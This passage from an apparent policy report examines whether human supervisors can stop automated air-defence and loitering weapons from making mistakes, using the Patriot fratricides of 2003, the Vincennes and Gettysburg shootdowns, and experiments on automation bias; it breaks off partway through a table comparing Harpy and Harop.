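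Sceptics thought the test was easy. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), pointed out that Iraq fired slower missiles than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot had trouble with low-flying cruise missiles. The board accepted that the targets were relatively slow but considered them somewhat demanding, partly because Patriot had to intercept them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads. Even against slower missiles, nine intercepts in nine attempts is a good result, and Hawley himself thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles.

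Many of the failures were also outside the weapon. The RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement. Better routes home might have kept the jet clear of the battery. The Defense Science Board noted that, with about 60 Patriot units and so many flights, the radars probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could be expected to kill someone.

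These circumstances are a fair defence of Patriot's designers, but a weaker defence of relying on a human supervisor. Because the Tornado's transponder was silent and the data link was missing, the crew that shot it down saw nothing on the screen to make them hesitate.

The Directive's limit to materiel targets would not have protected the jets either, because the screens showed each one as a missile. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary how the rewritten Directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops (Gallego, 2026).

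### What changed afterwards

The first change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. Every shot now needed the Air Force's specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast to get that approval, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

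The Army then added a control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, so crews don't have to rely on keeping launchers in standby. The Army also increased oversight of engagement decisions and added cases like those of 2003 to its training, where instructors now teach crews to question the computer's classification. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

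It is hard to say how well the American changes work, because Patriot didn't fire again in that war and so combat didn't test them. Results from exercises were discouraging. The Pentagon's test director, J. Michael Gilmore, said of a test shortly before 2011 that Patriot required more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Six years later, Hawley wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script, and that training hadn't become much longer. Crews may have improved since.

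Weapon Safe would probably have saved White if he died because of a misunderstood order and a forgotten automatic mode. It requires the crew to approve a launch instead of vetoing it, so a launcher can't fire just because someone has made it ready. It would have helped the Tornado less, because the crew that shot it down had a minute to think, believed the symbol and would very likely have approved the launch.

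## Aegis warships: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024

Aegis is a combat system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Nearly all of the US Navy's major surface warships carry it, as do some allied ships, according to The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat*. The Navy developed it because its older weapons couldn't cope with many anti-ship missiles arriving almost at once, a speaker recalled in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*.

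Like Patriot, Aegis can fire without a person approving each shot. But when Aegis cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and a US Navy jet in 2024, each ship's captain had decided to fire.

### Rules written before the attack

Scharre, in *Army of None*, describes four settings for an Aegis engagement:

- **Manual:** a person carries out the engagement directly.
- **Semi-Auto:** the computer works out how to hit the target, and a person decides whether to fire.
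- **Auto SM:** the computer does more of the work, but a person must still act before a missile launches.
- **Auto-Special:** the ship fires at any track that meets conditions the crew has already set, unless a person stops it.

Auto-Special is the only Aegis mode that makes the sailor a supervisor as the Pentagon's 2023 Directive uses the term. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the same ability more loosely, listing Aegis among the systems that can attack "under defined conditions" without a human firing each shot.

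The crew defines the conditions in "doctrine statements", which are rules about things such as a track's range, height and speed. Different threats can have different settings, so a captain might let the ship fire by itself at missiles but require a person's approval before it fires at an aircraft.

Some of the rules from 1988 are public. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists several that were active on the cruiser USS Vincennes. One labelled an unidentified track "assumed enemy" if it was more than 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Another sent an identification signal to tracks around the ship once a minute. Two more were supposed to alert the crew to inbound aircraft at 45 to 55 miles and again at 15 to 30 miles.

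These rules only sort tracks, but a firing rule is built the same way. Suppose a captain lets the ship fire at anything below 300 feet, faster than 500 knots and heading for the ship. The officer who writes the rule may have hours to consider what else could fit that description, such as a friendly jet coming home low and fast. Once the rule is active, the computer checks each track against the three conditions. It doesn't check whether the officer's reasons still apply. If friendly jets change their route home, somebody has to remember the rule and update it, or notice the mistake after the engagement has begun.

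In automatic mode, people therefore exercise most of their judgment before the attack, as a crew does when it sets a Phalanx in advance. A supervisor who has to cancel a shot then has only seconds to notice a problem that the officer who wrote the rule missed despite having hours.

Orders to people can have the same effect. In 1988, American ships in the Persian Gulf had instructions to label every air track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A sailor on the Vincennes gave Iran Air Flight 655 that label within about a minute of take-off, when nobody on the ship knew what kind of aircraft it was. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, later said he would have the instruction corrected.

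### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, after one group of boats had fired at its helicopter. Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off for Dubai at 10.17 Iranian time, 27 minutes late. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with military aircraft, and headed towards the ship. Two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner about seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected it, killing all 290 people on board.

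Aegis had recorded the radar data and the crew's button presses. Investigators could therefore compare what the system held about the aircraft with what the crew reported or later remembered:

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, to about 12,400 feet just before the captain turned the firing key | Descending over the last 15 miles or so; several sailors remembered about 7,800 feet |
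| Speed | About 380 knots, almost steady at the end | Increasing; two sailors remembered 445 to 450 knots |
| Transponder | Mode 3 only, which both civil and military aircraft use | Also Mode 2, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 to 4 miles from its centre line | Off the centre line and apparently moving into an attack position |

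The transponder error began with a device that read replies from one distance at a time, and the operator had to adjust that distance by hand. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner moved away, the device kept reading replies from the airport. The weather that day also carried radio signals unusually far, so the Mode 2 reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

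The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and a colleague typed that label onto the big screen, so a person's conclusion appeared beside the radar data. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft.

The crew's belief that the airliner was descending is harder to explain. The petty officer who kept reporting a descent had a console that showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was convinced a fighter was attacking, he may have unconsciously rejected information that didn't fit. The investigators also thought he might have confused range with altitude. The large screens couldn't show changing altitude, so checking his reports meant looking at a small readout. The captain's adviser on air threats had one directly in front of him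 and didn't check it. He said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt his colleagues.

When the aircraft was still more than 25 miles away, an officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show he had heard. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors also thought it was a civilian flight, and their captain judged it no threat. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship.

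Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. He got permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but did not fire immediately.

Rogers decided to fire as the aircraft came within about 10 miles. His reasons included these:

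- The aircraft had left a partly military airfield and was flying straight towards his ship.
- His crew had reported an F-14 that was descending and speeding up.
- The aircraft had not answered repeated radio warnings.
- Intelligence had warned of an Iranian attack around the Fourth of July weekend.
- His missiles would be less likely to hit at closer range, while an Iranian aircraft might be able to fire a missile from up to 13 miles away.

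He also had in mind the attack on the USS Stark the year before. The first false report of a descent reached him only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. The missiles launched 17 seconds later and took another 21 seconds to reach the airliner, which was then about 15 kilometres from the ship, ten times the effective range of a Phalanx.

Firing also required several other people to press the right buttons. The officer coordinating air defence kept pressing the wrong ones and getting the message "select weapon". Another sailor requested a missile-guidance radar more than 20 times before the system assigned one.

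A person authorised the shot and others had to help carry it out, so the Vincennes case is evidence about judgment under pressure rather than about a runaway weapon. The 38 seconds between the turn of the firing key and the first hit might have been long enough to cancel the attack, but only if someone had realised the mistake. The investigators' timeline doesn't record anyone trying to cancel it.

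### Whether better information would have saved the airliner

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in Aegis. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that, because even with the correct altitude, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft that was coming from a military airfield and not answering. Crowe also noted that an aircraft at 13,000 feet was still low enough to attack.

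The Pentagon's public account at first repeated the crew's mistake. Crowe announced that the plane was at 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

As the findings began to leak, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the operators, not on Aegis. It was fair to clear the radar, which had measured the aircraft correctly, but less fair to blame operators who had to find an important number on a small readout during a gunfight. Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. When the Pentagon released the report, officials promised to change the displays and disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

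The Vincennes case gives some support to people who want more automation, because the computer's data were better than the crew's reports. But whether an automatic ship would have spared the airliner depends on the rule its crew had written. The ship would not have fired on an airliner at 380 knots if the rule covered only very high, very fast targets, but it would still have shot the airliner down, without the captain's hesitation, if the rule covered any "assumed enemy" that came within 10 miles.

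### The Gettysburg's two shots

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for defending the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts against air attack in the Red Sea. American aircraft had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans expected.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets within about a minute in 2024. The jets were returning to the carrier, and the cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first missile destroyed one jet moments after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation a year later.

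The cruiser had two main ways to recognise friendly aircraft electronically, and both were unreliable. One was Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. It had been failing for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening. The other was its IFF equipment, which reads coded replies from aircraft. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on several intermittent faults. The equipment sometimes displayed old replies or failed to match replies with the ships' shared radar picture.

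The sailors on duty didn't know that the IFF system wasn't working properly, so a missing reply looked more like a sign of an enemy.

Other checks were weak. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar plane overhead also had radar problems. Observers on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew labelled the two jets "unknown".

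As on the Vincennes, the captain decided to fire. The published accounts don't give the Aegis setting, but the investigators treated the attack as his decision and called it "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They also found that he had lost awareness of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it. The Navy relieved him of command about a month later.

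The US Navy's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) puts more weight on the group as a whole. The causes it gives are too little training together, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" (people on the cruiser speaking up when something looks wrong). The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

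### Whether anyone tried to stop the missiles

The strike group's staff first saw signs of trouble when its military lawyer noticed friendly markings on what people had taken for a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes, by which time it was far too late for either jet. Investigators also found that the cruiser's crew had ignored or not heard calls to cease fire.

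Even after launch, the ship can in principle make this kind of missile miss by cutting off its radar beam. In the last seconds of flight, the missile homes in on the beam's reflection from the target, and without it the missile should lose the target. In the days after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was investigating whether the Gettysburg had switched off guidance for the second missile. The published accounts of the final report don't say whether it had.

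The second missile's miss doesn't show whether anyone on the cruiser intervened, either. The pilot had switched on his afterburners to outrun it, and the jet's crew saw its rocket motor burn out before it passed behind them and fell into the sea. The missile may have lost its guidance or been unable to catch the jet. Even if someone on the cruiser did intervene, the margin was so small that the jet's crew had their hands ready to eject.

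Any attempt to stop the firing failed to prevent the first unintended hit or the second launch, although the second crew had already seen the first jet explode. The airmen could see the ship was making a mistake but had no quick and reliable way to stop it.

### What more time would have changed

On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available in the control room. A few more seconds could have been enough for someone to read it aloud, and a few more minutes might have allowed the crew to ask an air traffic controller about the flight. But the aircraft was covering five or six miles a minute, so waiting another minute would have let a real attacker get within about five miles of the ship. Crowe blamed the lack of time on how close to the airport the ship was fighting.

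More time may not have helped a person who had already made up his mind. The petty officer who kept reporting that the plane was descending had the correct reading in front of him throughout. Rogers heard that the plane might be civilian at least two minutes before he fired, but he was too busy with the gunboats to look into it himself, so a second officer with no other duties might have helped more than an extra minute.

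More time would probably have helped the Gettysburg's crew only if someone had used it to ask the carrier which aircraft were still flying. The IFF was faulty, but the sailors believed it worked, so they had little reason to question a missing reply. The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado in 2003 was in a similar position, with a minute to decide and nothing on the screen to raise doubts.

For the Gettysburg, the useful time to act was in the preceding weeks, when the Navy could have fixed the faults, warned the crew about them and had the ships train together. A Navy official told The War Zone that the IFF problem wasn't limited to the Gettysburg or to cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

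For the stopping-time condition, both crews could press the buttons fast enough, but like the Patriot crew, they had trouble noticing and judging the problem.

Both captains also had more control than the supervisor of an automatic weapon, because nothing launched until they agreed. A supervisor in Auto-Special would have had the same displays and reports, but would have had to object before the ship fired in order to stop it. It's hard to see why a veto would have worked better in either case.

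### The Red Sea record

The Gettysburg's two mistaken shots, fired within a minute, are a poor guide to how well Aegis ships usually perform. According to a chart in the investigation, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. More than 30 American surface warships took part in the wider fighting, a Navy official told The War Zone. Shortly before the Gettysburg's mistake, American ships and aircraft had shot down several Houthi drones and an anti-ship cruise missile, according to Fortune (2024). Earlier that year, USS Gravely had used its gun to stop another cruise missile about a mile from the ship.

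Warships did not intercept a weapon in each of the 200 attempts, because aircraft shot down some of the weapons and others may have missed or crashed. If warships correctly fired at 100 incoming weapons, a number chosen only for illustration, the Gettysburg's two mistakes would make up about 2% of the targets, compared with 18% for Patriot in 2003. The true share could be higher or lower, but even 2% would be serious for pilots who have to land near these ships every night.

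The record is good evidence that crews and automation together can protect ships from real attacks, often with very little warning. Other crews did this despite having some of the same software faults as the Gettysburg. The record is much weaker evidence that a supervisor can stop a bad automatic shot, because the published figures don't separate automatic engagements from those a person approved, and they leave out engagements that someone cancelled. The Gettysburg's crew may have cancelled one that night, since Air Force Times reports that they targeted a third Super Hornet but never fired at it.

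## Experiments on whether supervisors notice errors and step in

Researchers plant the errors in these experiments, so they know how many a person could have caught, which accident records can't show. But nobody's life is at risk, the errors come far more often than in real operations, and most of the volunteers are students or members of the public.

Most of these experiments test noticing and judging, the steps that went wrong with Patriot and on both Aegis cruisers.

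### Attention on a long watch

The Royal Air Force asked the British psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals. In work published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small, regular steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

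A fall of that size alone wouldn't make a weapons crew ineffective. A sailor who catches nine errors out of ten at the start of a watch might catch eight after half an hour. Mackworth's volunteers knew that a signal would come sooner or later, but a sailor at a Phalanx panel may go a whole career without seeing the gun pick the wrong target.

Two experiments in the late 1970s used a mock-up of a highly automated air traffic control display, which is closer to a crew's screen. In one, 48 men watched for two hours and reported ten small changes in each half-hour. They responded more slowly with 16 aircraft on the screen than with four or eight, and their performance didn't decline over the session when there were only four or eight. In the other, 26 men and 26 women watched 16 aircraft, and their responses slowed over the session.

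So the decline seems to depend partly on how much a person has to watch. That could weaken supervision during a saturation attack, although boredom is unlikely then. The experiments are more relevant to the quiet hours before an attack, when a crew might miss a failing transponder or a friendly jet that the computer has mislabelled.

In all three experiments, people had to spot a change that anyone could recognise. A weapons crew has a harder job, because a friendly aircraft with the wrong label can look like an ordinary target.

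### When the machine is nearly always right

Psychologists use "complacency" to mean checking a machine less because it has worked well so far. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested whether complacency makes people miss failures. Volunteers monitored an automated system that sometimes failed. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others.

After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures than those monitoring a system whose reliability varied, but only when they also had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

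Someone with three tasks will spend the least time on the one that seems to need the least attention, which is usually sensible. A later review also found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

Making a weapon more reliable can therefore make its supervisor less likely to stop the errors that remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gun's program picks the wrong target in 10 of every 1,000 engagements and an alert supervisor stops eight of those errors, so two get through. Engineers then improve the program until it makes one error per 1,000 engagements. The supervisor, who now rarely sees an error, stops only 30% of them, so an average of 0.7 get through per 1,000 engagements. The improved gun is safer overall,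 even though its supervisor now misses most errors. A military service could reasonably field that gun because of its program, but it would be harder to justify skipping senior review because of the supervisor.

The volunteers were not a weapons crew, and they failed within minutes. The Patriot crews of 2003 had much more reason to trust their system than anyone could gain in an afternoon.

### Approving a shot and vetoing one

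Engineers often describe automation on a ten-point scale. Cummings and Guerlain use it in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* to plan a control system for missiles. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the person.

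A Phalanx in manual mode is at roughly level 5. In automatic mode it is probably closer to level 7 than level 6, because the gun doesn't pause to let the sailor object. The Pentagon's 2023 directive doesn't require a pause either.

Even if people were exactly as attentive at level 5 (approval) as at level 6 (veto), their lapses could harm different people. Suppose a supervisor is looking elsewhere for one track in five. If the weapon needs approval, it doesn't fire at those tracks, so a friendly aircraft survives but a real missile may get through. If the weapon fires unless vetoed, it fires at all of them, including any friendly aircraft.

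Fear of blame may also discourage a veto. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A sailor might therefore expect more blame for stopping a gun just before a missile hits the ship than for letting the gun shoot down a friendly helicopter.

There is little evidence on whether people are also less attentive when they only have to object. Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, has worked on this problem for years, but her missile experiment with Guerlain doesn't settle it. The US Navy was developing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight, and the researchers wanted to know whether a computer should recommend which missile to use against a new target. They trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half. Each student then made two choices on paper,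 one with recommendations and one without, while a classmate timed them.

The students decided significantly faster with recommendations, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall. For half of them, a spoken briefing contained intelligence that made the computer's first choice wrong. These students chose wrongly more often than those whose recommendation was right. The experiment therefore shows that bad advice can lead people to make mistakes, but it compares advice with no advice. In both cases, a missile would have changed course only if the student chose it.

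In a drone experiment that came closer, one operator managed four simulated drones and had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit, with one of four levels of automated help. At the highest level, "management by exception", the computer acted unless the operator objected. Operators did best on several measures at this level, but they also showed signs of automation bias. This fits the usual argument for automatic guns, that they perform better as long as the computer is right.

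Approval is no guarantee either, since both Aegis captains gave it.

### Following advice about whom to attack

One of the few experiments on automation bias with military participants took place in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In it, 236 cadets saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wing and tail shapes whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

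Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in a 2022 survey of nine countries. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

Those percentages overstate how careful people were, because they include many trials in which the AI's advice was right. A statistical model in the study covers only wrong advice and adjusts for age, practice scores and other differences. The estimated chance of following wrong advice in that model is about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

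This is encouraging, though it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets knew more about AI, and they took the test three years later, when more people had used AI. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. Guessing between the two possible answers would get 50% right, so the typical member of the public had little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's.

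A bigger limitation for supervised weapons is that the experiment tested only whether cadets acted on bad advice. It gave them no chance to make the mistake that the supervisor of a gun in automatic mode mostly makes, which is failing to act when the system gives no warning.

The cadets weren't noticeably better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure may be too high, because the researchers counted people as following the advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of trials roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. Some of the recorded rejections may therefore be cases where people kept a right answer because the AI agreed with it.

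They also cite the Vincennes as a deadly example of people rejecting correct output. They incorrectly write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but it did have the correct altitude, so the incident still supports their general point.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the original survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, found that people who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. The estimated chance of people switching their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz is the former official who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Directive.

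A switch wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The survey also compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show how one person changes while learning. Still, it gives armies some reason to worry that a short introduction to an AI system will increase a crew's trust faster than it improves the crew's judgement.

Another set of experiments had far worse results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people eight pictures of possible drone targets for 0.65 seconds each, marked as enemy or civilian. They then showed one picture again without its mark, and the person had to remember whether it showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the person answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with the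 person half the time.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot disagreed with the online volunteers, their final answers were less accurate than random guesses would have been. Making the robot look or behave more like a person had little effect. People in both groups were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, which suggests they took the deaths seriously even in a simulation.

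Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the robot did introduce itself as fallible. But nobody told the volunteers whether their answers were right, so it was hard for them to discover that the robot was useless. If a person is right 72% of the time and a good robot is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in about 32% of trials:

*0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 ≈ 0.32*

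That is about four disagreements over 12 trials, compared with six for the random robot. Few people would notice the difference, and the online volunteers had an understandable reason to defer to the robot, since they rated it as more capable at the task than themselves.

The cadets and Holbrook's volunteers behaved so differently partly because their tasks differed. In the easier West Point rounds, a cadet could check the advice by looking at the aircraft again, while Holbrook's volunteers had only a fading memory to rely on. Kahn and colleagues also counted trials in which the AI agreed with the person, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

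The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in some ways closer to Holbrook's volunteers, because they couldn't easily check the computer's answer either. They also saw that answer before forming their own opinion, which probably made it harder to doubt. Unlike the volunteers, they were trained soldiers in a real war. Holbrook and colleagues say they weren't trying to reproduce how the military identifies targets.

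### What might help

The 1993 complacency experiment suggests that a supervisor should have no other tasks, which supports having a second officer on a ship like the Vincennes. But Mackworth's volunteers had no other tasks and still got worse the longer they watched, so that officer would need short shifts.

Mackworth's results suggest replacing the supervisor about every half-hour, since much of the decline in performance comes early. He also found that a telephone call during the session could restore it. A ship could try both, though half-hour shifts require more trained people, and each new supervisor has to learn which aircraft are where. A handover during an attack could easily do more harm than a tired supervisor.

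Crews could also practise on failures. The varying reliability in the 1993 experiment had a slightly similar effect, because people who couldn't count on the machine kept checking it. Hawley's course for Patriot soldiers centred on this kind of practice.

Laboratory training is much shorter. In an experiment on complacency, Singh, Tiwari and Singh compared 30 and 60 minutes of training among 120 people who weren't pilots. A result after an hour would be weak evidence about the effect of the years of work that Hawley thinks a Patriot operator needs. The West Point survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, also can't show whether the cadets will be as careful after five years of working with a machine that is almost always right.

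Planting false alarms or fake errors during a real watch, not just in practice, might keep a supervisor checking. But people who hear too many false alarms tend to ignore the system, and in air defence that could mean hesitating over a real missile. The fake errors would also have to appear on a screen that couldn't fire the gun.

Telling people how far to trust the machine seems to help some of them. The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when told that its testing and training were still under way. The comparable public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). So the cadets used the information, even though it described the adviser only in general terms and gave no live estimate of how likely each identification was to be right.

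A live estimate could be more useful, particularly because operators in the drone experiment tended to treat all probabilities alike when the display didn't show uncertainty. But the estimate has to be accurate. On the Gettysburg, where the IFF was faulty, a display that treated a missing reply as strong evidence of a hostile aircraft would have made things worse. Most people followed Holbrook's robot even though it said it could be wrong.

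Cummings and Guerlain chose a different remedy for their missile controls. Their next prototype would find every missile that could reach the new target, but wouldn't recommend one. They cite an experiment with pilots handling ice on their aircraft. Accurate advice helped, but pilots given wrong advice did worse than pilots given none. The study recommended displays that show the current situation instead of telling people what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

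That could suit a captain who has a few minutes to decide about an unknown aircraft. It wouldn't help someone supervising a gun in automatic mode, where the program has already made the decision. That supervisor needs information that doesn't depend on the same radar, such as a camera feed or a list of friendly flights. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs make people check the computer's answer independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

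### Students, cadets and trained crews

Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers, so it may not apply to trained crews, who know their equipment, have drilled together and care much more about the result. The West Point findings give this concern some support, since the only military group in these experiments did about twice as well as the public.

But laboratory experiments can also overstate how well people notice errors, because volunteers suspect that something will go wrong, and it usually does within the hour. A crew that has seen the same system work correctly for months has less reason to check it. Training hasn't removed the problem in practice, either. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examined cases from aviation, Patriot and Aegis and concluded that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even among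 highly trained users. The inquiries into the Tornado and the Vincennes described similar behaviour in people with far more training than any volunteer.

The experiments are good evidence that people predictably miss errors when they have other work, when the machine has been reliable, and when they can't check its answer. They aren't precise enough for estimating how often the crew of a particular gun would stop a bad shot. For example, a cadet's 8% error rate with aircraft pictures doesn't simply carry over to a sailor with two seconds to react.

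The armed services could measure that directly by putting real crews in simulators and occasionally making the computer mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. A crew would have to catch 59 of these errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 20, because a crew that misses exactly one in 20 still has about a 5% chance of catching all 59.

With one planted error in each eight-hour shift, that would take 472 hours. Planting several errors in each shift would be much faster, but the crew would soon learn to expect them.

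## Uncrewed vehicles, loitering munitions and swarms: stopping a weapon by radio

People standing next to a weapon can shut it down by hand if its controls fail. If the weapon is on a drone or an uncrewed boat many kilometres away, the supervisor needs a radio link to see what it is doing and to stop it. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the 2012 exemption for supervised weapons required people to be in the same place as the weapon, and that the 2023 version dropped this requirement.

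### What distance adds to the stopping time

A signal relayed by a satellite in geostationary orbit travels about 72,000 kilometres up and down, which takes about a quarter of a second. The video has to reach the operator and the order to stop has to travel back, so about half a second passes even with perfect equipment. Compressing and encrypting the video adds further delay.

A remote operator also sees less than a supervisor on a ship, where a lookout may spot a helicopter that the gun crew has missed. The operator mostly sees what the camera is pointing at, and as a drone dives, the target fills more of the picture and less of the surroundings is visible.

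Then there is the chance of losing the link altogether. CSIS calls this "tether" the one critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because jamming, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it. The stopping-time condition for a remote weapon therefore has an extra term at the start, and it holds only while the link works:

*time for the picture to arrive + time to notice + time to judge + time to act + time for the order to arrive + time to halt < time to harm*

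Suppose a drone is diving at 60 metres per second towards what its software has classed as an army truck. At 600 metres, the video becomes sharp enough to show that the truck is an ambulance. The time to harm is then 10 seconds. With invented but plausible figures, the operator saves the ambulance over a fast link and loses it over a slow one:

| Step | Fast link | Slow link |
|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the operator | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
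| Operator notices the markings | 2 s | 2 s |
| Operator decides the target is wrong | 3 s | 3 s |
| Operator presses abort | 1 s | 1 s |
| Order reaches the drone | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Drone turns away | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 9 s | 11 s |

The deadline for an abort depends only on the final two steps. Over the slow link, the order has to leave the operator at least 3.5 seconds before impact, when the drone is 210 metres from the ambulance. But the picture is 1.5 seconds old, so the drone still appears 300 metres away on the screen. An operator who waits for a better look can miss the deadline without knowing it.

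If an enemy jams the link, the order to stop never arrives. The link is most likely to fail during an engagement, because an enemy jams hardest where the drones are attacking. In a war, an operator who would catch 80% of errors, with a link that works 90% of the time on average, would therefore stop fewer than the 72% of errors that multiplying the two rates gives.

An enemy could also try to take over the link and send false orders. Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for deleting a 2012 phrase about losing control of a weapon "to unauthorized parties". An official said the change was for technical accuracy. The deletion probably matters little, because the 2023 text still requires designers to protect weapons against interference by unauthorised parties.

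### Harpy and Harop

Two loitering munitions made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) show how a radio link can let a person control an attack. Harpy, the radar-hunting drone that can circle for up to nine hours, needs no operator after launch. DIMSE, a database of Israeli arms exports, describes it as a "fire and forget" autonomous weapon that troops launch from a vehicle behind the battle zone. For Harop, the later model, engineers replaced the radar-seeking sensor with a daylight and infrared camera and put a person in control of the attack, according to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022).

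| | Harpy | Harop |
|---|---|---|
| How it finds a target | Matches radar signals with a stored library | Sends camera pictures to an operator |
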